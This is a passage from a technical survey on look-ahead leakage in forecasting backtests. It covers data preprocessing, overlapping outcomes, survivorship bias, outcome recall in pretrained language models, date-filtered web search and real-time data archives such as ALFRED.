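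Leaks can also enter through the target. Many of these models forecast each component separately and add up the forecasts, and they train on target components computed from the whole record even when the inputs are not. *Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) corrected both the targets and the inputs in forecasts of water levels at three Chinese stations. With one method of splitting the series into components, this raised a standard accuracy measure, on which a perfect forecast scores 1, by 6.4%, 28.8% and 7.0%. The older scheme already used past-only inputs, so these gains came from better training.

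Decomposing the whole record at once does not always make a model look more accurate. In *Comparative study of rainfall prediction based on different decomposition methods of VMD*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2023) forecast monthly rainfall in the Huaihe basin and measured a typical error of 9.02 with step-by-step decomposition and 16.44 with whole-record decomposition. The step-by-step model also predicted rainfall directly instead of component by component, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the leak.

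Even without leakage, components may add little beyond what a simpler model can provide. Forthman and colleagues added wavelet inputs, computed only from past data, to a neural network that otherwise used two months of a drought index. The network's error fell by 6–10% for an index based on three months of rain but did not fall for one based on six. A linear regression on the last 7 to 12 months was at least as accurate for every series, which suggests that the wavelets had helped mainly by including data from earlier months.

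### Filling gaps

The straight-line fill for October 2025's missing price index, described earlier, used November's value. The same leak arises when an analyst converts monthly data to weekly data, even with the right publication dates. A straight line from the consumer-confidence figure of 27 October 2026 (91.9) to that of 24 November (103.3) gives:

| Monday | Interpolated | Known at the time | Days since publication |
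|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | 94.3 | 91.9 | 6 |
| 9 November | 97.2 | 91.9 | 13 |
| 16 November | 100.0 | 91.9 | 20 |
| 23 November | 102.9 | 91.9 | 27 |

By 9 November, a model's inputs show the index rising by about 2.9 points a week, two weeks before the jump surprised economists. Carrying the last published value forward instead avoids this leak, and adding the value's age as another input lets the model learn to rely less on old figures.

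Filling a gap with the column's average is a milder form of leakage, similar to scaling. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), a paper about a forecasting program, reports that computing fill values and outlier limits on the whole training period, instead of separately within each round of cross-validation, changed scores by 0.03 or less. Cross-validation holds back each part of the data in turn and tests on it. The program is meant to prevent leakage, but an earlier version had this flaw until a referee noticed it.

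### Choosing variables and settings

Suppose the planners have 50 candidate covariates, all unrelated to sales. Over 104 weeks, the best of them will typically have a correlation of about 0.25 with sales by luck. If the planners pick it using all 104 weeks, fit its weight on the first 78 and test on the last 26, it will appear to cut the squared error by roughly 4%, because the test weeks helped to choose it. If they pick the best covariate using only the first 78 weeks, it will raise the squared error by roughly 8%, and they will correctly reject it.

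The effect grows when there are more predictors than rows. Gogas generated 80 rows with 120 predictors of pure noise. Choosing predictors once on all the training rows gave a cross-validated AUC of 0.77, which would suggest a useful model. Choosing them again within each cross-validation round, without the held-back rows, gave 0.42, near the 0.5 expected by chance.

Choosing model settings can leak test data in the same way as choosing variables. Researchers may try several model sizes, or random starting points for the same model, and report the one with the best test score. In Gogas's simulations of a random walk, which no model can beat, reporting the best of ten models on the test data produced a false success in 32% of cases.

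The past-only procedure repeats every choice at each decision time, or at each refit, with only the data available then. Forthman and colleagues ranked their wavelet inputs on a training period, chose how many to keep on a later validation period, and left a third period untouched for the final test. This procedure doesn't remove the analyst's hindsight, and neither does using past vintages. A team that adds a shipping-cost covariate in 2026 because shipping costs mattered in 2021 has used the 2021 outcome to choose it.

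### Overlapping outcomes, purging and embargo

Many forecasts cover several periods at once. Suppose planners forecast every Monday the total sales for the four weeks that begin the following Monday. The outcomes for neighboring Mondays then share three of their four weeks. If a random split puts one Monday in the test data and the next in the training data, the model is trained on a total that includes most of the sales in the test outcome.

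*Purging* removes training rows whose outcomes overlap those of the test rows. An *embargo* also removes some rows just after the test block, because their inputs may contain test outcomes. Marcos López de Prado, a finance researcher, developed cross-validation with both safeguards in 2017. Suppose the test rows are the five Mondays in June 2026 and the model's inputs include sales in the previous four weeks:

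| Rows dated (2026) | Outcome weeks begin | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27 April | Up to 25 May | Train |
| 4 May | 11 May to 1 June | Purge: the last week was not over on 1 June |
| 11 to 25 May | 18 May to 22 June | Purge: outcomes overlap the test |
| 1 to 29 June | 8 June to 27 July | Test |
| 6 to 20 July | 13 July to 17 August | Purge: outcomes overlap the test |
| 27 July to 24 August | 3 August to 21 September | Embargo: inputs include test outcomes |
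| From 31 August | From 7 September | Train |

The outcome for the 4 May row shares no week with the test outcomes, but it was still incomplete when the first test forecast was due. Gogas's general rule is to drop the last h − 1 rows before the test if outcomes become known h periods after the forecast. Here h is 5, so the rule drops four rows. The user chooses this setting in the program.

Even with purging and an embargo, a model that forecasts June with weights learned partly from September uses information that was not available at decision time, however wide the gap. This can be a reasonable compromise for comparing models when data are scarce. To estimate live accuracy, the planners should train only on rows before each test date and still purge the last four of those rows. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that it is normal for test data to move into the training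 set as the forecast date advances.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of a related mistake, cutting a series into overlapping input windows before dividing it into training and test data. They forecast daily temperature with a neural network. With ten-fold cross-validation, the mistake made errors look up to 20.5% smaller. With a single split in time order, the difference was usually under 5%, because windows can cross only one boundary. They used one series of 1,462 days. Even without the mistake, their ten-fold test trained on days later than the test days, so the gap between the measured errors and errors in live use could be larger.

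### Who is in the sample

The choice of which rows to include can leak future information as much as the values in them. Elder's dot-com example covered only companies that had survived. This *survivorship bias* can also make a harmful covariate look helpful. Suppose five of ten companies with heavy debts fail and lose investors everything, while the other five gain 60%. Ten companies with little debt each gain 10%. The companies with heavy debts lose 20% on average, but the average among survivors is a 60% gain.

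| Group | Average return, all companies | Average return, survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt | −20% | +60% |
| Little debt | +10% | +10% |

A model trained only on companies that survived will learn to buy indebted companies, because the ones that failed are missing from its data. The list of survivors can be replaced with a list of the companies that existed on each decision date, including those that later failed, with their final losses. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems built on language models and found reported controls for survivorship in 48 and reported time-ordered splits in 50. Some of the other systems may have had controls that were not reported.

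*Back-filling* happens when a unit joins a database and its earlier records are added too. (Epidemiologists use a similar word for late reports, which are a different problem.) Suppose two investment funds open in 2022, and one earns 15% a year while the other loses 5%. In 2024 the successful fund joins a database and supplies its full record, while the other closes without ever joining. The database now shows an average return of 15% for 2022 and 2023, but an investor choosing one of the two at random in 2022 could expect only 5%. The analyst should treat the date of entry as the publication date and drop everything the fund reported about earlier years.

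Experts can leak the outcome by coding a variable after the event. For example, the National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had started in December 2007. A backtest that includes a column marking recession months gives the model that judgment almost a year early. Ratings of political stability are harder to fix, because a coder who knows that a war broke out may score the preceding year as more dangerous than it seemed at the time. Nobody can recover the score the coder would have given without that knowledge. Researchers can either use ratings published before the event or hire coders who don't know how each case ended, which is difficult for famous cases.

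In panel data, leakage can also occur between units. If an analyst holds back the last fifth of each store's record and the records end on different dates, one store's training data can cover months in which another store is being tested. Information about a heat wave or strike that affected both stores then leaks from the training data into the test. Splitting every store's record on the same calendar date prevents this.

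### Which channels matter most

Measurements of these leaks come from different kinds of data, so their sizes are only loosely comparable:

| Processing step | Apparent gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all rows | 0.005 AUC or less | Roth, undated tables |
| Choosing variables on all rows | 0.018 AUC with more than one variable per ten rows | Roth, 49 undated tables |
| Choosing variables on all rows, noise only | AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.42 | Gogas, simulated data |
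| Reporting the best of ten random starts | 0.045 AUC | Roth, undated tables |
| Splitting dated rows at random | 0.023 AUC | Roth, 14 dated tables |
| Building windows before the split | Up to 20.5% lower error | Albelali and Ahmed, one series |

Some of these gains shrink with more data. Roth found that reporting the best random start added 0.137 to AUC with 50 rows but only 0.005 with 10,000. Choosing the best model by its test score still added 0.039 with 10,000 rows.

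The table omits centred averages and whole-record splitting because the hydrology studies mostly report which model won, not an effect size that can be compared with the others. For dated covariates, these two steps probably belong at the top of the table, as does interpolation between published values. All three can put next week's value directly into this week's row, and adding more rows does not reduce this leakage. A team with limited time should check these steps and its variable selection before the mean it used for scaling.

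Fixing one leak may barely change the score when others remain. Roth combined four leaks in one analysis, and in 92% of data sets the total gain in score was smaller than the sum of the gains from each leak alone. A team that corrects one step and sees no change therefore can't tell whether that step was harmless until it has corrected the others.

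## Look-ahead inside pretrained models and searched text

Most processing leaks disappear if the forecaster repeats every step at each decision time with only the data available then. The forecaster can't do this with a pretrained model, because another organization has already trained it, often on data from years after the decisions in the backtest. Web search has a similar problem, because searching for old pages today returns their current versions.

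### Input dates and parameter dates

Chen and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a backtest: the inputs must predate the decision, and so must the data used to fit the model's parameters. In their example, an analyst forecasts stock returns for January 2010 using returns through December 2009, but with a model trained on data through 2015.

The 2010 forecast meets the input requirement and breaks the parameter requirement. It depends on two things,

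forecast = f(x, θ),

where x is the return history and θ is the set of parameters. Under the admissibility rule, θ dates from the end of 2015 at the earliest. A model trained through 2015 has fitted six years of recovery from the 2008 crash and may have learned that long rises follow crashes. A forecaster in January 2010 had seen ten months of that recovery.

Splitting the analyst's own data in time order does not fix this, because it does not change the developers' pretraining data. Leaving the target out of the training data is not enough either. A model trained on American share prices through 2015, but on no French ones, can still contain information about the euro crisis of 2011, because a crisis moves many markets at once. Chen and colleagues call this indirect exposure.

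A model designed in 2024 still has some hindsight even if its training cutoff is early enough, because nobody had that design in 2010. Chen and colleagues therefore use "point-in-time" to describe only the training data.

### Testing whether a language model recalls the outcome

Language models can turn text into covariates. For example, the retailer's planners could ask one to score each week's economic news as good or bad for sales. In a backtest, though, the model's training text may include articles about what happened after that week.

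Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, devised a test for this leak. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a stated training cutoff of December 2023, using 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about US companies from 2012 to 2023. The test has six steps:

1. Give the model a dated headline and ask whether it is good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. Code the answer as a forecast F of +1, −1 or 0.
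2. In a separate prompt, give only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the next trading day. Ask whether the price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option.
3. Read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the three answers. The recall score R is P(up) + P(down), so it is near 1 if the model commits to a direction and near 0 if it favors "unknown".
4. Regress returns on P(up) − P(down) to check that the recalled direction is informative.
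5. Test whether F predicts returns better when R is high.
6. Repeat everything for dates after the training cutoff, when the model cannot have learned the outcomes.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the recall question with Kodak. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares traded up by about 318%. Given only the name, the ticker and the date 29 July 2020, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Given the headline, it answered "good" with a stated confidence of 1.0. Most people would also have called the loan good news, so this one forecast cannot show whether the recalled jump affected it. Step 5 looks for the effect across many headlines, with the regression

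return = φF + ηR + δ(F × R) + company and date effects + error.

If the model uses recalled outcomes in its forecasts, the forecast F should predict returns better where recall R is strong, which makes δ positive. Gao and colleagues estimated δ at 0.162 (t = 3.64). A forecast one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when R was 0 and 0.30 points higher when R was 1.

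The recalled direction also predicted returns without any headline. That relationship came entirely from the half of the sample with higher recall scores. The recall score averaged 0.41 and peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, after the cutoff, none of 7,806 recall questions produced a score above 0.0001.

They then ran the test on 106,994 earnings call transcripts from 2006 to 2020, which the model used to forecast capital spending two quarters later. Recall was much rarer here, with an average score of 0.03. A one-standard-deviation increase in the recall score strengthened the forecast's effect by about 12%, compared with 32% for the headlines.

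### What the recall test cannot detect

The test can detect a leak, but it does not estimate how much the leak contributes to measured accuracy. It also needs some cases with strong recall and some with weak recall to compare.

The test can also miss the worst leaks. In Gao and colleagues' mathematical model, regressing the outcome on the best leak-free forecast gives a slope of 1. If the forecast contains half of the later surprise, and the surprise has the same variance as the predictable part, the slope is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2, and the test detects the difference. But if the forecast reproduces the outcome exactly, the slope is 1 again. A model that reproduced some outcomes exactly and forecast the others without leaked information would therefore pass. Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assumption.

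δ can also be positive when the model makes no use of what it recalls. The model is most likely to recall days that received heavy coverage, and news may move prices more on those days, in which case F would predict returns better where recall is strong. The proof rules this out by assuming that returns are equally variable at every level of recall, which is doubtful when recall peaks in 2020, a turbulent year.

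The check on later dates is little help here. The recall score barely varies after the cutoff, so δ is almost impossible to estimate, and an insignificant value (t = 1.06 for the headlines) is unsurprising. In the capital-spending data, the recalled direction still predicted spending after the cutoff (t = 2.98), although it was never more than 0.00001 away from zero. This cannot be recall, but the regression compared different companies within an industry, so these tiny probabilities may reflect what kind of company each one is.

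The test also assumes that the model answers "unknown" only when it has no relevant information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that casts doubt on this. GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When told its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues caution that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

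Despite these limits, the test is easy to run. It needs no retraining, only the probabilities of the model's answers, which a forecaster can approximate by asking the same question many times. Recall also does not seem to explain everything, because the headline forecasts still predicted returns in 2024, with a larger effect than in the earlier years (0.44 percentage points per step, against 0.21).

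### Numerical models trained past the decision

Some pretrained models forecast numbers directly. Chen and colleagues tested a published collection of five model variants trained on the daily returns of US companies. The developers had trained a separate version of each from scratch for each year-end, so the 2009 versions contain no data from 2010. Chen and colleagues used the models to forecast the US stock market's return above the short-term interest rate over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, giving 20 combinations of model and horizon.

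Every version received the same return history. The admissible version's training data ended the year before the forecast period began. Chen and colleagues compared it with versions trained through the forecast year and through each of the next two years. The later versions had a higher average squared error in 18 of the 20 combinations. The table shows two of the models at the six-month horizon. Each figure is the percentage reduction in squared error relative to forecasting the average past return.

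| Model | Trained through the year before | Through the forecast year | Through the next year | Through the year after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos Tiny | 17.44 | 12.77 | 4.86 | 6.91 |
| TimesFM 20M | 11.69 | −3.79 | −22.62 | −8.25 |

Newer training data helped slightly as long as it ended before the forecast. Moving from a version one year out of date to the admissible one cut the average error by 0.72 points on this scale. Adding one more year, which takes the training data past the decision, raised it by 5.65 points. Chen and colleagues do not establish why. The developers trained each version separately, so the versions differ in more than the added year of data.

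The result depended on the training data. When the models were also trained on companies outside the United States, the later versions were more accurate in 12 of the 20 combinations, with a median gain of 1.37 points. Adding a set of published return series for investment strategies turned this into a median loss of 3.64 points. The admissible versions trained only on US companies were the most accurate in 16 of the 20 combinations, which makes the gain with global training less impressive.

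A backtest is not a safely pessimistic estimate just because its leak lowers accuracy. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the effect from the training dates alone, since US and global training gave opposite signs. An analyst who compared a leaky version of TimesFM with a simple average in the table above would have rejected a model whose admissible version was useful. The only way to learn whether the leak helped or hurt is to run the admissible version, which makes the leaky one unnecessary.

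### Language models that did gain

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) found gains from look-ahead. They trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each annual cutoff from 2013 to 2024, and used them to score 61,290 stock headlines from 2014 to 2024. The admissible test scored each year's headlines with the model from the previous year's cutoff, while the leaky test scored all of them with the latest model. They repeated both tests with models from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which are about three times as large.

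| Model family | Return per standard deviation of the signal, admissible | Same, leaky | Sharpe ratio, admissible | Same, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 0.283% | 0.330% | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Point-in-time model | 0.296% | 0.327% | 3.37 | 3.52 |

The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return divided by its volatility. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 0.264%, the return associated with one standard deviation of the difference between the leaky and admissible signals. It is larger than the gains in the table because it measures a different quantity. A third family of dated models showed no consistent gain.

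Some of the premium might come from better language comprehension instead of recall. The 2024 version of DatedGPT averaged 41.8 on general language tests, slightly above the 2013 version's 39.4. Yan and colleagues think data quality is an unlikely explanation, because they trained each version on about the same amount of text and the larger models performed consistently across versions.

A model can probably memorize outcomes more easily from text than from numbers. News articles report what a named share did on a particular date, so a language model can learn the answer itself. The numerical models learned from daily returns of single companies but forecast monthly returns for a whole market, so they had little chance to memorize the answer and could benefit from look-ahead mainly through general patterns.

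### Date-filtered search

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. To backtest one, researchers usually set the search engine's date filter to the day of the question. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited this practice on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google, restricted to dates before the question opened, and repeated the search on DuckDuckGo. A language model then rated each page for information from after the question opened.

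| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major later information | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

When two people rated 134 of the pages, the model's rating matched theirs for 76%, and most disagreements were between neighboring ratings. El Lahib and colleagues identify four ways in which later information got through the filter:

- Publishers update pages without changing the original date. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches through 2023, although the question dated from November 2021.
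- Old articles carry new links. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the same question.
- A missing event can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which settled a question about whether one would start by 2024.
- Stated dates can be wrong. A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

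Leakage was more common for older questions because the pages had more time to change. About 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model answered 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff.

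| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major later information or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The leaky pages cut the score from about 0.24 to 0.10, while dozens of clean pages barely improved it. A developer who saw only the improvement could easily have credited it to good searching.

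These figures overstate the effect on a typical backtest. El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions because at least one page revealed the answer, and in the leaky runs they removed all the clean pages. If leaks helped only on the 41% of questions where Google returned the answer, a backtest's average score would be about 0.19.

### Leaks in the ranking and in the questions

A page with no later information in its text can still leak such information through its rank in search results. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with a filter for pages from before 2020. Highly ranked results included an article about how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date except in light of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Checking a page's text cannot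 catch this leak, because the later information affects which pages rank highly.

The choice of test questions can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who is tested in 2025 and knows that the question has already been resolved can deduce that the answer is no. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set had resolved early in this way. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping only questions that would be resolved by the test date whatever the outcome.

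### Filtering the results by content

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure. It admits a question only if the model's stated training cutoff is earlier than the search cutoff, which is the day before the answer became known. It filters the search by date, and a second language model then removes any result that mentions something after the search cutoff. The second model is not given the question or the answer, so it cannot select results according to the outcome.

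Ma and colleagues ran four models on 300 questions without search, with both filters, and with the date filter alone. They scored each model by the percentage of available points it earned.

| Model | No search | Date and content filters | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

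Removing the content filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points. In the main test, the best and worst of 27 model configurations were only 11 points apart, so the choice of filter could matter more than the choice of model.

Not all of that increase is leakage, because the content filter also removed legitimate material, such as published schedules and predictions about later events. It kept only 40–43% of the results, and in one case it wrongly classified a September 2025 page as later than an April 2026 cutoff.

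Some leaks survived both filters. In a sample of 10,000 filtered results, a reviewing model flagged 137 (1.37%) as stating later facts, and people confirmed all of them. People then checked 1,000 of the results the model had passed and found no leaks. That finding is consistent with up to about 30 more leaks among the rest.

Leaks affect a larger share of questions than of results. In the four-model comparison, about seven results per forecast survived filtering. If each result had an independent 1.37% chance of leaking, about 9% of forecasts would include at least one leak. The true share is probably lower, because leaks are likely to cluster on the same questions.

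A date cutoff can also leak the answer when a question's recorded resolution date is later than the day the outcome became known. The recorded resolution date for a question about the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix was 8 June, so the procedure allowed pages from 7 June, including a race report that named the top three drivers. One model configuration found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts, while another configuration of the same model did not search and scored zero each time.

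### Comparing the remedies

The four main remedies address different requirements, so a system that uses both a pretrained model and web search usually needs more than one.

| Remedy | Fixes the parameter dates? | Fixes the dates of searched text? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only after the training cutoff | Yes, if the stated cutoff is right | No | A short test period |
| Train models on dated text | Yes | No | Computing, and weaker models |
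| Mask names and dates | No | No | Lost legitimate information |
| Freeze web pages in advance | No | Yes | Early collection, and fewer pages |

Testing on data from after the model's training cutoff is the simplest remedy, but it leaves little data. Gao and colleagues had 7,568 headlines from 2024, compared with 91,357 from the earlier period, and the standard error of the forecast's effect was about four times as large in the 2024 sample. The shortage is worse for quarterly targets, since a model with a December 2023 cutoff has only 11 finished quarters for testing by December 2026. Switching to a newer model shortens the test period again.

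Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues note that developers publish them to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee a test without leakage, and that the stated date may not account for later data used to refine the model. They suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, starting the test at the model's release date. Even then, later information can leak in if the developer updates the model's standing instructions after release. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024.

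Models trained on dated text allow much longer backtests. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 graphics-processor hours for each of their twelve versions, or 24,000 in all. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of dated web text. These models perform nearly as well as Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B on tests of common sense and language comprehension.

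Both are small models, and the dated ones are clearly weak. On MMLU, a four-option general-knowledge exam, the 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 23.7%, about what guessing would give. Such a model can sort headlines into good and bad, but an analyst cannot use it to estimate how a much stronger model would have performed in 2015.

Yan and colleagues filter text by the date a crawler collected each page. This is safe because a page collected in 2015 may be much older but cannot contain text from 2016. They also rebuilt the question-and-answer examples that teach a model to follow instructions, because modern models write most such examples and can introduce later facts. The replacements use only words from a dated source document plus simple connecting words. A modern model still chose the documents and wrote the questions, so a little hindsight could remain in the selection.

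Masking is easy but the least dependable of the four. With the name removed, the Kodak headline becomes "Company triples on loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients", which still identifies the company to a model trained on 2020 news. Removing the loan and the drugs as well would hide the company, but it would also remove information an investor legitimately had that day. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which neither masking nor instructions to respect a historical date prevented recall. A forecaster who masks anyway can rerun the recall test on the masked headlines to see whether δ shrinks.

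Frozen web archives keep pages as they were when collected. But someone must collect the pages before the outcome is known, so an archive begun today cannot support a backtest of 2021. Ma and colleagues add that newer models, with later training cutoffs, need new questions and new collections, and that an archive covers less than the open web. El Lahib and colleagues recommend archives but did not test them.

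An archive also needs its own search method. One existing system ranks pages with live Google search and then shows only those in its archive, so what is considered important today can still affect which pages it selects. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word matching or with an older model, and accept that this may find much worse pages.

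## Storing data so that past information can be rebuilt

A frozen web archive keeps pages as they were on the day they were collected. Numerical data needs to be stored the same way but seldom is. When an agency revises a figure, a typical database overwrites the old number, so nobody can look up the earlier value.

### Two time stamps for every value

Snodgrass, in *Developing Time-Oriented Database Applications in SQL*, distinguishes two times for every stored fact. *Valid time* is when the fact was true in the world, and *transaction time* is when the database stored it. For a forecaster, valid time is the reference date. Transaction time can be later than the publication date, because a value may reach a database some time after it is published.

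A table with both times is *bitemporal*. Each row has a reference date, a value, and the dates between which the database treated that value as current. When a revision arrives, the database closes the old row by filling in its end date and adds a new row. Nobody edits or deletes closed rows, because past states depend on them. To rebuild the information set for a decision at time t with action margin Δ, the forecaster selects the rows with

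start ≤ t − Δ < end.

Valid time and transaction time are independent, and valid time can be later. In Snodgrass's example, a cattle yard recorded on Thursday 19 March 1998 that workers would castrate a group of calves the following Monday. A query for what was on record on Friday 20 March includes the plan. The same design solves the retailer's problem with its promotions calendar. If marketing adds a December discount on 2 December, the new row's transaction time starts on that date, so a backtest of the decision on 23 November leaves the discount out.

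### One decision, three answers

Suppose the planners store monthly growth in national retail sales as follows. The figures and dates are invented, and a dash means the value is still current.

| Reference month | Growth | Stored from | Stored until |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.4% | 16 April | 14 May |
| March 2026 | 0.1% | 14 May | – |
| April 2026 | 0.6% | 14 May | 16 June |
| April 2026 | −0.2% | 16 June | – |
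| May 2026 | 0.9% | 16 June | 16 July |
| May 2026 | 1.1% | 16 July | – |

In August, the planners backtest the decision they made on Monday 18 May. They need an *as-of join*, which matches each decision with the newest value available when it was made. Two common shortcuts give different answers.

| Method | Month found | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Join on the reference date | May | 1.1% |
| Join on the publication date, overwritten table | April | −0.2% |
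| As-of join on the full table | April | 0.6% |

The first method makes the mistake described earlier for the confidence index. It uses an ordinary download, in which May's row is dated 1 May, although no figure for May existed until 16 June.

For the second method, the planners add each month's first publication date to the download. The code now finds the right month, but the table holds only the latest values, so it returns a number that replaced the original on 16 June. This error turns growth into a decline, and it is the harder one to catch because every date in the result looks correct.

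The as-of join first keeps the rows that were current on 18 May, which are 0.1% for March and 0.6% for April, and then takes the newest month, April. If the code picks the newest month first, it selects May, which has no value on 18 May, and a later step may fill the gap with something else.

Some tables have a "last updated" column instead of a publication date. In this example, the column would read 14 May for March, 16 June for April and 16 July for May, so for a decision between the first two dates, a join on it returns March's 0.1%. That value was public, so there is no leak, but the join misses April's figure, which was also public, because it was revised later. An annual revision changes the "last updated" date on years of rows at once, after which the join can find almost no data for earlier decisions.

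Real series change as much as the invented one. The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15* (2021) traces revisions to the US job figure for January 2008. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first reported a loss of 17,000 jobs on 1 February 2008 and revised it to a loss of 22,000 on 7 March. By March 2021 the figure was a gain of 11,000. The change from a loss to a gain came in February 2011, three years after forecasters would have needed the figure.

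### What the archives hold

The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, which went online in 1999, is the oldest of the three archives discussed here. It has one spreadsheet per variable, with reference dates in rows and vintages in columns, like the GDP table shown earlier. The vintages often start much later than the observations. For example, the figures for gross domestic income, which measures the economy from the income side, go back to 1947, but the first vintage is from February 2005, or May 2015 for most components (Philadelphia Fed, 2025).

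Each column in these files shows the data available in the middle of a month. If an agency publishes a series on the 10th, February's column includes a number that a forecaster did not have on 3 February, so January's column is the safe choice for a forecast made that day.

Archives contain mistakes too, and their keepers correct them. The Philadelphia Fed's *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set* lists the corrections:

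- In 2003, staff changed a business investment figure from 533.8 to 553.8 in the vintages from February 1996 to May 1997, where someone had mistyped it.
- In 2002, they deleted some figures for bank reserves, which had probably been revised, because they did not have the revision report.
- A government shutdown had prevented the usual housing report in December 1995. In 2006, staff filled that vintage with November's data, which is what a forecaster would have had.

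Two researchers who download the same vintage in different years can get different numbers. Anyone who wants to reproduce a backtest exactly has to keep the downloaded file, or at least record the download date.

The St. Louis Fed's archive, ALFRED, covers far more series. *Economic Data as Snapshots in Time* (Stierholz, 2005) describes how the bank built it. Staff had saved a copy of FRED, the bank's main database, every Friday since December 1996, and they matched these copies to release dates. For 25 series they went further back, and an intern typed in the old numbers. These were hard to find because virtually every library had thrown out its oldest press releases, and in some cases neither the agency that issued them nor the Library of Congress had a copy. Electronic files had fared worse, because people had overwritten them to save disk space.

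Weekly copies can also miss short-lived values. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* (2026) mentions an index of economic policy uncertainty whose release on Wednesday, 6 January 2021, contained an erroneous 300% spike. The publisher corrected it the next day, so a copy made that Friday would hold only the corrected value. A backtest using that copy would get better data than a model that ran on the Wednesday.

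ALFRED uses Snodgrass's scheme and stores a value again only when it changes. In 2005 it held 2.2 million values, compared with 1.1 million without any history. Saving complete copies would take much more space. For one monthly series covering 20 years, saving a full copy every month adds up to 28,920 values. ALFRED's method needs about 3,100 rows if each figure goes through 12.9 versions, the average that Agyekum and Obese counted for US payrolls.

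Three features of ALFRED can mislead a forecaster:

- Vintages generally start only when the bank adds a series to FRED, as The FRED Blog notes, so a long series may have a short archive.
- The two databases share the same web addresses, and the default is today's data, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FRED versus ALFRED*. A program that leaves out the historical dates gets the latest vintage without an error message.
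- The St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Periods* defines the dates in whole days, with both ends included. BLS publishes the jobs report at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, so a query for 1 February 2008 returns the loss of 17,000 jobs even for a decision made at 8:00 that morning. A forecaster who decides before the release should ask for the previous day.

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University runs an epidemic database called COVIDcast. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 170 of its indicators, drawn from 12 sources. Every observation has a "time value", the date of the events, and an "issue date". A query can request the data as of a past day, but it returns the latest version by default. Many of the outside sources keep no accessible record of their own revisions, so Delphi may have the only copies of earlier versions.

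The issue date is the day Delphi released the number, not the day the source did. In an example from Delphi's *Date Coding and Revisions*, an estimate of doctor visits on 1 May 2020 has an issue date of 5 May. That is the right date for a forecaster who relies on Delphi, but a hospital with its own feed could have had the data sooner.

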